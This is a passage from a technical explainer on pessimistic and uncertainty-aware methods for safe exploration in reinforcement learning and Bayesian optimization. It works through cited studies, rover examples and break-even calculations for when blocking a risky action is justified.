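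To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, each in proportion to its belief, and calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. Suppose the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and the agent is certain that the mentor would take the new route. The mentor would earn 0.4 more than the agent's worst-case value under model A and 0.3 more under model B, so the agent defers 20 per cent of the time when it draws A and 15 per cent when it draws B. Overall, it defers at about 16 per cent of its steps.

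Sooner or later the mentor drives the new route, which gives the agent the feedback its own caution had prevented it from getting. If the drive goes as A and B predict, the agent's belief in C falls. Once A and B together account for more than 95 per cent of its belief, the agent stops considering C and takes the new route itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result, which they sum up as "pessimists respect precedent". For any event that has never happened, such as the rover crossing a certain ridge, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it.

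The proof pairs the true world-model with a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. No evidence before the event can distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a constant fraction of the true model's weight. If β is high enough for the agent to consider the twin, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else, or defers if all its options look equally bad.

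Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. This helps with dangers nobody has anticipated, but the argument applies equally to harmless events. Whether the first crossing of the ridge would be safe or fatal, the agent has a twin model that predicts disaster, so it avoids crossing. If the mentor crosses safely once, the agent sees some reward where the twin predicted none and can discard the twin. If the mentor also avoids the ridge, the false alarm remains, and the agent can still match the mentor's performance because the mentor never crosses either. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

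The level of pessimism this requires can be extreme. The chance that the agent sets a dangerous precedent is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the twin's weight relative to it. If w is 1 per cent and c is 0.1 per cent, keeping that chance to 1 per cent takes a β of 99.99999 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the starting belief in the true model. If it reached 50 per cent, a β of 99.9995 per cent would be enough.

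Their results have other limits. The safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results on performance and deferring hold only in the long run and don't specify how long the agent needs to catch up with its mentor. The calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models, and those sets must contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The safety theorem also doesn't cover events that the mentor causes while in control, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. This is less demanding than supervising the agent, since a careful driver may stay away from a hazard without being able to recognise one in someone else's plan.

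A higher β doesn't make the agent copy its mentor exactly either. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns a half. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up picking heads more than half the time. That is an improvement here, but designers can't assume that an agent confined to its mentor's actions will choose them in the same proportions. Cohen and Hutter expect, but don't claim to prove, that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations support with at least that much confidence.

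### A safe policy and a learned model

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, replaces the mentor with a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or on old records. They assume this policy already meets the safety budget. The agent reverts to it whenever its pessimistic forecast of the total cost reaches the budget.

This allows the agent to test a suspected danger gradually. Suppose the budget is 10 and a rover has used up 4 when it reaches a shortcut. It forecasts that starting down the shortcut and then reverting to the cautious policy would use 3 more, and it adds a penalty of 5 for its model's uncertainty. The total of 12 is over the budget, so it reverts at once. But the drive so far has improved the model, and later drives improve it further. Once the penalty falls to 2, the total is 9 and the rover can enter the shortcut.

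The training encourages such tests. In simulated runs, the agent gets a bonus wherever its model is uncertain. A run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent is credited only with a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The agent therefore benefits from finding plans that beat this estimate without triggering the cautious policy. When Wendl and colleagues left out these early endings in two tasks, the agent kept incurring high costs. With them, it relied on the cautious policy less and less as training went on.

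Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the safety budget and the agent's total shortfall against the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. False alarms that reduce reward must therefore fade, even though the agent refuses the actions concerned. To deal with one-sided feedback, the proof assumes that the cautious fallback policy varies its actions at random around a preferred one. Every action then has some chance of being chosen, including those that would be refused if the agent's own plan proposed them, so the fallback provides some evidence about them.

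The amount of variation matters enormously. The bound on the shortfall contains the factor

exp(D² ÷ 2σ²)

where D is the width of the range of actions and σ is the standard deviation of the cautious policy's choices. For a single control that runs from −1 to 1, this factor is about 3,000 when σ is 0.5 and about 5 × 10²¹ when σ is 0.2. A cautious policy that hardly varies its actions thus leaves the guarantee true but useless in practice. The random actions also have to be safe enough for the cautious policy to stay within the budget. That is reasonable when the budget limits expected cost, since a rare risky action adds little to the average. It would be much harder to accept if a single accident were intolerable.

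Wendl and colleagues varied the strength of pessimism both in the starting policy and during learning. They trained three starting policies for a simulated navigation task, PointGoal2, with different degrees of caution and therefore different initial rewards. SOOPER reached optimal performance from all three without exceeding the cost budget. They then varied the uncertainty penalty during learning on a task where a cart must swing a pole upright. Larger penalties reliably kept costs within the budget and sacrificed little reward, although smaller ones performed better. These results suggest that a very cautious start mostly delays good performance if the agent can keep learning, whereas a large penalty during learning can continue to reduce reward somewhat.

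The fallback also affects how fast the agent learns. Wendl and colleagues compared their trained cautious policy with a fallback that only braked, using a navigation task with a goal half the usual size. Braking kept the robot safe, but the agent learned more slowly than with the trained policy. Agents that had to learn their own plan from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

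Wendl and colleagues also ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its simulator-trained starting policy, and its measured costs stayed within the limit throughout. However, the car started afresh after each episode, and the researchers leave learning without resets to future work.

### Trying the option at deployment

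An agent can also test a doubtful option by trying it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training agents to do this, called NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"). Like other offline agents, a NEUBAY agent learns from fixed records, but it aims for the best average result over the models that fit those records, without giving extra weight to the worst. It also remembers the episode so far, so it can change its behaviour if an option turns out badly.

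Ni and colleagues' simplest example is a slot machine with two arms. The known arm pays out half the time, and the records contain no plays of the other. The predictions of the agent's learned models differ about ten times as much for the unknown arm as for the known one. If the designer penalises this disagreement heavily enough, the agent plays the known arm all 100 times, however good the other arm is. Without a penalty, the agent tries the unknown arm briefly and then keeps playing whichever arm looks better. They found that the agent without a penalty earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the unknown arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

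In more complicated tasks, dropping the penalty brings back the overestimation that conservative methods exist to prevent. NEUBAY limits this overestimation with long simulated runs. The value estimate from a run adds the predicted rewards along the way to a learned estimate of all later rewards, which is the part most prone to inflation. With a discount of 0.99, that learned estimate is weighted at 95 per cent after 5 steps but at less than 1 per cent after 500. NEUBAY commonly plans 64 to 512 steps ahead. It stops a run when its 100 learned models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records, but it doesn't penalise the agent for reaching that point. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold so that runs ended sooner, value estimates rose sharply and scores often collapsed, falling to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

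They tested the method on 33 datasets from simulated robots and compared it with leading conservative methods.

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score so far on 7 of the 33, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It did relatively well where the records were poor or fairly varied, and badly where they were decent but narrow. On average, it scored lower than the best conservative method on all four groups of tasks, slightly lower on one set of walking robots (80.1 against 83.6) and much lower in mazes (28.8 against 64.9). The results show that pessimism isn't always necessary, but they give no reason to abandon it generally.

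Ni and colleagues also put the penalty back and changed nothing else. The table shows average scores, excluding tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Penalty weight | Walking robots (D4RL) | Walking robots (NeoRL) | Handling objects | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
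| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A heavy penalty reduced every average, and in the mazes even a tiny one lowered scores drastically. But with the right penalty, scores on some individual datasets rose sharply, from 54.2 to 105.8 on medium-quality hopper records and from 24.5 to 48.2 on random ones. A fall ends the hopper's run, which might explain why the penalty helped. But the two-legged walker can fall too, and NEUBAY got its highest walker scores without a penalty.

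NEUBAY's success seems to depend on trying things at deployment much more in the mazes than on the walking robots. Ni and colleagues trained a version that saw only the current state and so couldn't learn from a trial within the episode. This cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes, but only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walking robots, and raised it slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8, on the NeoRL ones. Most of the walking robots' score seems to come from better planning with the learned models, and little from testing doubtful options.

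The comparison also relied on trials that might be too risky to run on a dangerous system. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset according to how well the finished policy performed in the true environment. This is common practice and did no damage in their simulations, but on a real rover, each unsuitable setting could cause an accident.

The case for testing at deployment depends on how much the agent could lose in a bad trial. Suppose the unknown arm pays out either 10 or 90 per cent of the time, and five plays are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, the agent loses about 2 payouts by trying a bad arm and gains about 40 by trying a good one, so a trial is worthwhile if the chance of a good arm is above about 5 per cent. Suppose instead that a bad arm breaks the whole machine on the first play. The agent loses the 50 payouts it would have collected from the known arm, so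 a trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a good arm is above about 56 per cent. It also can't use what it has learned, because it has no plays left. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that allow adaptation during use, and suggest that designers can restore the penalty where safety is critical.

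## How a pessimistic design can still miss a catastrophe

A penalty for uncertainty protects an agent only where the agent recognises that it is uncertain. The agent has to estimate both the danger of a state and its own uncertainty, and if both estimates are low at a dangerous state, it will enter even if k, the weight on uncertainty, is fairly large. The same k still keeps the agent out of safe states where its estimated uncertainty is higher, so a designer can accept a lot of overcaution and still lose the machine.

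### Error bands that are too narrow

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on its error band containing the true function at every point in every round. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of sets the band's width by a rule of thumb, often 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations, instead of using the number the theory requires. This makes the band narrow enough to be useful, but the guarantee no longer applies.

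To find out whether this matters in practice, the researchers generated 100 random functions and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, starting from known safe points. With a band of two standard deviations, 28.62 per cent of runs on the worst function tried at least one unsafe option, compared with an average of 3.95 per cent across all 100 functions. A designer who tried this setting on only a few functions could easily conclude that it was fairly safe.

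In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of noisy readings for each of 100 functions and checked whether the function stayed inside the band. On average, it left the band somewhere in about 27 per cent of cases, though this share varied enormously between functions. Many of these errors are harmless, because the agent makes an unsafe choice only if the error leads it to certify as safe a point whose true value is below the safety threshold.

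Fiedler and colleagues then set the band's width to the number of standard deviations that the theory supports. That number is an allowance for noise plus the function's RKHS ("reproducing kernel Hilbert space") norm, a measure of its roughness. The norm is calculated by describing the function as a sum of bumps whose shape is set by the Gaussian process's kernel. With a common type of kernel, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Reproducing a sharper feature takes several taller bumps that partly cancel out, which raises the norm. The test functions all had a norm of 10, so the band extends more than ten standard deviations each way.

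| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm understated at 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| True norm, 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm overstated at 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, described below | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

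Final performance is the true score of the option the method recommends, on a scale where 0 per cent is the safety threshold and 100 per cent is the best score anywhere. Using the true norm prevented every violation, but about 30 per cent of runs never started. Doubling the norm more than doubled that share without making the runs safer, because there were already no violations.

An overstated norm can halt exploration. Suppose a rover reads a safety level 1.5 above the threshold at its seed, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.1, and safety can change by at most 1 per metre. If we ignore the allowance for noise, a norm of 10 puts the lower end of the band 0.5 above the threshold, so the rover can classify ground up to half a metre away as safe. A norm of 20 puts the lower end 0.5 below the threshold, so the rover can't classify any new ground as safe. It could narrow the band by taking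 more readings at the same spot, but Fiedler and colleagues allowed only 20 rounds per run because real trials are often expensive.

### Avoiding the norm, or estimating it

The designer therefore needs a norm that is neither too low nor much too high. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how fast a motor can heat up, but can't convert that into a figure for the norm. The designer also can't tune the figure by trial and error, because every trial already has to be safe.

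Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps SafeOpt's certification rule but replaces the lower end of the error band with the reading minus the largest possible noise. With a reading of 3 and noise of at most 0.5, for example, the true value is at least 2.5. If the noise limit and the cap on how fast safety can change are right, every point the rule clears is certain, rather than just very likely, to be safe. The Gaussian process now only helps choose where to measure, so an overly narrow band can waste readings but can't make the rover unsafe.

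Fiedler and colleagues also found that the rule itself can cause false alarms. Noise can push the reading at a point barely above the threshold below it, and an operator may stop the machine although nothing is wrong. They suggest subtracting twice the noise limit, as they did in their tests, which prevents these false alarms but makes the method a little more cautious.

LoSBO had the best final performance in the table, perhaps because it could explore with a narrow band at no risk. However, there is no proof that it will explore thoroughly, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to in unusual cases. They also calculated the cap from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody could do with a real machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests physical knowledge and detailed simulations as sources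 for a cap, and leaves users to judge case by case whether the assumptions hold. If the cap is too low, LoSBO can classify a dangerous point as safe, just as SafeOpt can.

Other researchers still use the norm but try to estimate it from the readings. Many functions fit the same readings. A program can calculate the norm of the smoothest one, but the true function may have a spike between two readings, which would make its norm larger. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that finite data therefore generally give only an underestimate, which is an error on the unsafe side. It proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation improves as readings are added.

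Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use random functions to set the bound on the norm instead. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates the norm of each, and sets the bound near the top of the range. At their settings, it may discard nearly 80 of the largest norms. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the bound was too low twice. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when the guessed bound was 1 and missed the best option when it was 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best option. It also tuned a real Furuta pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

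The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. At the paper's settings, the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only about 89 per cent, because the guarantee allows a 10 per cent chance that the bound is too low and a further 1 per cent chance that the band fails. Stricter settings would raise the bound and make the agent more cautious. The guarantee also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. An earlier version in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) assumed that the random functions are on average at least as rough as the true one. Both assumptions require a guess about what kinds of function occur in practice, instead of a guess about the norm.

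A pessimistic design may guess wrong near the edge of the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues describe a controller setting that brings a system slowly to rest at 0.9999 but makes it run away exponentially at 1.0001. Readings from the safe side might give little sign of this change.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Methods such as MOReL train several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This works only if the models give different answers where they lack data, but they usually share a design and learn from the same records. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that models with similar solutions produce low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Their disagreement does not directly measure how far a new case is from the training data.

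*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested how well ensembles trained to classify small photographs cope with heavily distorted versions. An ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks classified 95.2 per cent of normal images correctly, but only 57.5 per cent of the most distorted ones. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from under 1 percentage point to about 21. It was still the best method tested. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their parameters, showed almost no disagreement between members in any test, even on distorted images. A rule like MOReL's would have had almost no disagreement to detect. These image tests don't measure how often a robot would come to harm, but a robot's camera can also encounter fog, glare or dirt that its training images didn't include.

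Training more carefully doesn't necessarily help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in some cases, successful training removes the disagreement between models that should have signalled ignorance. Suppose 1 in 20 slopes is made of crumbly rock that gives way 98 per cent of the time, while the rest give way 2 per cent of the time, and the rover can't tell them apart in its photographs. The best single prediction for any slope is then about a 7 per cent chance of giving way. If the training works, every model learns this figure, so they all agree.

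An ensemble that reflected the rover's ignorance would have 1 model in 20 predicting 98 per cent and the others 2 per cent. The average would still be about 7 per cent, but the standard deviation would be about 21 percentage points. With k at 2, the rover would add two standard deviations to the average and get about 49 per cent. That is above the 10 per cent limit, so it would stay off the slope until it had tested the rock. When all the models predict 7 per cent, the standard deviation is zero, so the estimate stays under the limit and the rover drives up.

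The paper also covers the opposite case, where the records do not determine many of the predictions. In its simple linear example, the models then disagree because they started from different random numbers. Halving the spread of those numbers would halve the disagreement without adding any information.

Designers can check for false agreement where they know the right answers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement as the share of comparisons between two models in which both give the same wrong answer. In its example of five models and three test images, this happens in 12 of 30 comparisons. The measure can reveal shared mistakes on the test data, but it can't be calculated for dangers that nobody has recorded.

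### Hazards missing from a shield's model

A shield can compute every consequence correctly and still fail, because it accounts only for what its model contains. In the water tank example, the shield allows opening the valve at 93 litres because its model limits the inflow to 2 litres per step. If a pressure surge can push in 3 litres per step, the tank could need to hold 102 litres by the time the valve can close, which is more than its capacity. The proof is still correct for the tank in the model. A probabilistic shield with the same model would calculate a zero chance of filling the tank, and multiplying that by any safety factor would still give zero.

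When a learned model leaves out a hazard, the omission can be harder to notice. Many robots use an encoder, a network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A world model predicts how the latent state will change after each action, and a safety filter uses the prediction to decide whether to block the action. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that these systems can learn unsafe behaviour when the latent state lacks the information needed to recognise the danger. For example, an ordinary camera may not show whether a metal plate is hot.

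*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains how the same gap can cause both missed catastrophes and false alarms. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision for both. Suppose 100 situations share a latent state and 5 of them are dangerous. The filter can allow them all and miss 5 catastrophes, or block them all and raise 95 false alarms. More records of the same kind would only confirm the 5 per cent rate, so the filter would treat a hidden but avoidable hazard as random.

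The paper compares three ways of adding safety information: training a safety classifier on top of a finished world model, training the world model itself to predict safety, and training a separate encoder on safety labels alone. The separate encoder confused safe and unsafe states least often. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

Adding an ensemble to the world model doesn't solve this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains 5 or 10 predictors and uses their disagreement to detect unfamiliar situations, where a world model's predictions may be unreliable. But the predictors all learn from the same data and the same fixed latent states. If the encoder has dropped a detail, none of the predictors receives it, so its absence won't make them disagree.

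In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a pessimistic shield on agents that couldn't see obstacles and had to infer their locations from the rewards and costs the agents encountered. The obstacles were near the centre of the area during training but near the edges in the test. The shield takes the highest of several cost predictions for an action and makes the action less likely if that prediction exceeds the remaining budget.

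In two navigation tasks, the shielded agents at first had higher costs than the same agents without a shield. Their costs were lower from the third episode in one task and the second in the other, by an average of 25 and 20 per cent respectively over the rest of the test. The cost predictions may have been too low at first, or the shield may have let through actions it had marked as too costly, because it only makes such actions less likely. The results fit either explanation. Either way, using the most pessimistic prediction didn't protect the agents while they had little information about the new layout.

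The same shield was too cautious on a running robot, where it reduced cost by 81 per cent but also reward by 39 per cent. Kwon and colleagues suggest this was because its model made its largest prediction errors on that task. They prove a bound on how far the safety margin can shrink in one step, which depends on the errors in the cost predictions and the model. They say their method doesn't certify the safety of the whole system.

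### Rare accidents in familiar places

An agent's uncertainty about a state usually shrinks as it visits the state more often. A penalty like PEVI's, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, is ten times smaller after 300 visits than after 3. But after 300 visits without an accident, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the accident rate is still about 1 per cent per visit. The penalty can therefore be small while the rate of rare accidents is still poorly known.

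Suppose a bridge fails once in every 1,000 crossings on average, and a rover has crossed it 300 times without trouble. At that failure rate, the chance of 300 safe crossings in a row is about 74 per cent, so the clean record is weak evidence that the bridge is safe. The chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 crossings is about 63 per cent.

The number of future visits matters too. If each mission crosses the bridge 20 times, a 1 per cent chance of an accident per crossing means an 18 per cent chance per mission. Showing that the risk per mission is below 1 per cent would take about 6,000 crossings without an accident. A shield that sets an upper limit on the accident rate can require this many, but the rover would have to risk an accident on each crossing unless the evidence came from elsewhere, such as load tests or the records of other rovers.

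The past crossings also have to resemble the new one. If the rover made all 300 in dry weather, they provide little evidence about whether the bridge is safe in a flood. If the rover's latent state doesn't record the water level, a flooded bridge will look just as familiar as a dry one.

Some guarantees don't cover rare accidents. CQL's bound applies only to the average over a policy's actions, and SafeOpt's covers the underlying score of an option, not the result of each trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that noise can cause a trial of a safe option to return a reading below the threshold. Such a reading is harmless if the noise is only measurement error, but it can be a real accident if the machine behaves differently from one trial to the next. In that case, more readings would give a more accurate average but wouldn't make the next trial safer.

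### What a larger margin can repair

Raising k works best when the agent's error bands are too narrow by a known factor. Suppose a designer compares the rover's predictions with 1,000 new readings and finds that only 68 per cent lie within two reported standard deviations, when about 95 per cent should. If the errors are normally distributed, the reported standard deviation is half what it should be, and doubling k makes the bands wide enough. But the readings come from ground the rover has already cleared, so the factor could be larger outside that area.

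If the agent is confident and wrong, the k needed to keep it safe can be too large to use. Suppose the limit on judged danger is 10, and a ledge with a true danger of 50 has an estimated danger of 2 and a reported uncertainty of 0.1. The rover will stay off the ledge only if k is above 80. It would then also refuse any other place with the same estimated danger and at least as much uncertainty, which could include most of the safe ground it has yet to explore. If the reported uncertainty at the ledge were zero, no k would be large enough.

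A stricter limit on estimated danger might block the ledge, but it would also block everything else that looks equally safe. To distinguish the ledge from those other states, the designers have to change what the system can detect or represent. They could add a temperature sensor for the hot plate, train a separate safety encoder or include the pressure surge in the shield's model. But they must first suspect that something is missing, and the system's uncertainty estimate may give them no reason to.

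## How high the stakes must be to justify blocking

Whether caution is worth the safe options it blocks depends on how likely the danger is and how much worse a catastrophe would be than a missed opportunity.

### The break-even rule

The usual argument for blocking a doubtful option has four premises:

1. Entering a safe state brings a benefit B, which the agent gives up if it stays out.
2. Entering a dangerous state brings a loss C, which the agent avoids if it stays out.
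3. On the available evidence, the state is dangerous with probability p.
4. The agent should choose the option with the better expected result, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Entering then has an expected loss of pC and an expected gain of (1 − p)B, so blocking is right when

pC > (1 − p)B

If the probability p that an unknown state is dangerous is 2 per cent, blocking it is justified only when 0.02C exceeds 0.98B, where C is the harm of a catastrophe and B is the benefit of entering a safe state. The harm must therefore be more than 49 times the benefit. At exactly that ratio, a rover facing 100 unvisited cells, 2 of them dangerous, would do equally well by entering them all or blocking them all.

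By the same rule, the agent should block an option if its probability of danger, p, is above B ÷ (B + C).

| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of B | Block if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive this threshold and point out that it falls mostly at low cost ratios. Raising the ratio from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold by 40 percentage points, while raising it from 99 to 999 lowers it by less than 1 point. But showing that a risk is below 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as many accident-free trials as showing that it is below 1 per cent.

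Both B and C have to include later consequences. Suppose a shortcut would save a rover 1 hour on each of 200 trips, and the first crossing would show for certain whether it is safe. B, the benefit of a safe first crossing, is then 200 hours, so at a 2 per cent risk, blocking is right only if C, the loss from a catastrophe, exceeds 9,800 hours. C includes all the work a wrecked rover could no longer do.

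The second premise also assumes that staying out is harmless, which depends on the fallback.

### Smoke detectors and evolved fears

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as anxiety, coughing, vomiting and fever. Suppose someone hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile when the chance of a lion is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 per cent. This agrees with the table, because running saves a net 9,900 calories if there is a lion and wastes 100 if there isn't, a ratio of 99.

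Nesse concludes that these responses are normal even though 99 per cent of them will be false alarms. That figure is right only for noises exactly at the threshold. If half the noises that make someone run carry a 1 per cent chance of a lion and the other half a 50 per cent chance, about 75 per cent of the responses are false alarms. A well-set threshold can therefore produce many false alarms, but a high rate of them doesn't show that the threshold is well set.

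Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend the idea to human judgement. They propose that when one kind of error was regularly more harmful than the other during evolution, natural selection favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful error. This can increase the number of errors while reducing the total harm they do. Engineers bias fire alarms towards false alarms for the same reason, whereas scientists usually bias statistical tests against false positives, because they consider a false discovery worse than a missed one.

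McKay and Efferson object that unequal consequences of errors don't by themselves require biased beliefs. Someone who knows that a danger has a 2 per cent probability, and whose threshold for avoiding it is 1 per cent, will avoid it every time and be wrong 98 per cent of the time, without overestimating anything. The same behaviour could also come from overestimating how likely or how harmful the danger is, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal the cause. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tested the effect of unequal consequences with a model and an experiment in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. Both supported the conclusion that people facing such errors make more of the minor ones to avoid the serious ones. In the model, beliefs often still moved in the correct direction unless the built-in bias was strong.

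A designer can make a rover avoid a 2 per cent risk either by lowering its threshold or by inflating its danger estimates. Inflated estimates cause trouble when another system uses them. For example, if a cheap rover for which C is only 20 times B uses the inflated danger map of an expensive one, it will be more cautious than its own losses justify. If the estimates aren't inflated, each rover can apply its own threshold to the same map.

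### Limiting missed catastrophes first

The break-even rule requires a value for C, and designers may be unable or unwilling to assign a value to a death. In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the designer instead caps the share of dangerous states that the system may classify as safe, for example at 5 per cent, and then looks for the rule that raises the fewest false alarms within that cap.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) compares this approach with thresholds based on costs. It warns against adjusting a threshold until the observed error rate equals the cap, because the true rate still has a considerable chance of exceeding the cap.

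*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) offers a method with a guarantee. A program learns to give each state a danger score, then scores a set of dangerous examples that it hasn't trained on. It uses these scores to set a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the true miss rate within the cap. The number of dangerous examples it needs is at least

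log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

where α is the cap and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With both at 5 per cent, the answer is 59. This matches the number of accident-free trials a shield needs under a 5 per cent limit, but here all 59 examples have to be dangerous, and few designers have records of 59 wrecked rovers. Simulated wrecks can make up the number only if they resemble real ones.

With exactly 59 examples, the program has to block every state that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring example. One dangerous state that looks harmless can therefore cause many false alarms. Better training data can reduce false alarms by improving the scores, but the cap holds even if the scores are poor.

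Labelling errors can also make the method too cautious. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) reports that with mislabelled data, the standard algorithm kept the capped error very low but made many errors of the other kind. Suppose a robot's records label every interrupted trial as dangerous, although the robot would have recovered in some of them. The program then sets its threshold low enough to flag most of those safe trials too. The paper proposes an adjustment and tests it with known rates of mislabelling.

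A cap still implies a judgement about how bad a catastrophe is compared with a false alarm. In the earlier example of a rover that photographs its surroundings, the stricter threshold led to one fewer missed catastrophe and 24 more false alarms. Choosing it makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least 24 times as bad as the average cell lost to a false alarm.

The cap also does not account for how common dangerous cells are. If a system misses 5 per cent of dangerous cells, the rover enters one about once for every 1,000 cells it considers when 2 per cent of cells are dangerous, and about once for every 100 when 20 per cent are.

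### Risks that accumulate

An agent may take a 1 in 1,000 risk thousands of times. If each step carries an independent risk q of catastrophe, the chance of getting through n steps without one is (1 − q)^n.

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If the risk of death is 0.1 per cent per step, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 100,000.

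Repetition doesn't always change the break-even rule. Suppose each accident costs 10B to repair, and the agent can then carry on. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per step, each step has an expected repair cost of 0.01B and an expected benefit of almost B, so taking the step is right however often the choice comes up. Over 1,000 steps, the agent should expect about one accident, with a repair cost of 10B, and a total benefit of almost 1,000B.

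If the accident ends the mission, C depends on how much of the mission is left. Suppose a rover earns 1 point per step on a safe route and can take a shortcut that offers a bonus for one step but has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it. The bonus must be above about 1 point to justify the risk with 1,000 steps left, but only above about 0.1 points with 100 steps left. A fixed threshold would therefore be too lax at the start of the mission or too strict near its end.

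### Whether uncertainty deserves an extra penalty

The break-even rule uses the probability of danger but does not account for how sure the agent is of it. Suppose one cell has a known 2 per cent chance of tipping the rover over. Another has either no chance or a 4 per cent chance, and both possibilities are equally likely given the evidence. The second cell's chance also averages 2 per cent, so entering either cell once has the same expected loss.

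A pessimistic default treats the two cells differently. The second cell's standard deviation is 2 percentage points, so a rover that adds two standard deviations to its estimate puts the danger at 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, the break-even value of C is about 16 times B instead of 49. The penalty therefore has the same effect as multiplying C, the harm from a catastrophe, by about three.

Over repeated entries, the uncertain cell is safer on average. The rover has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 entries to the first cell and about a 56 per cent chance of surviving 50 to the uncertain one, because if that cell is harmless, it is harmless every time.

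An extra penalty therefore needs some other justification. One is that a penalty can offset the overestimation that comes from picking the highest estimate, but that justifies only a correction equal to the expected error. If the 2 per cent already takes everything into account, including how often such places prove dangerous, no correction is needed.

#### Aversion to unknown odds

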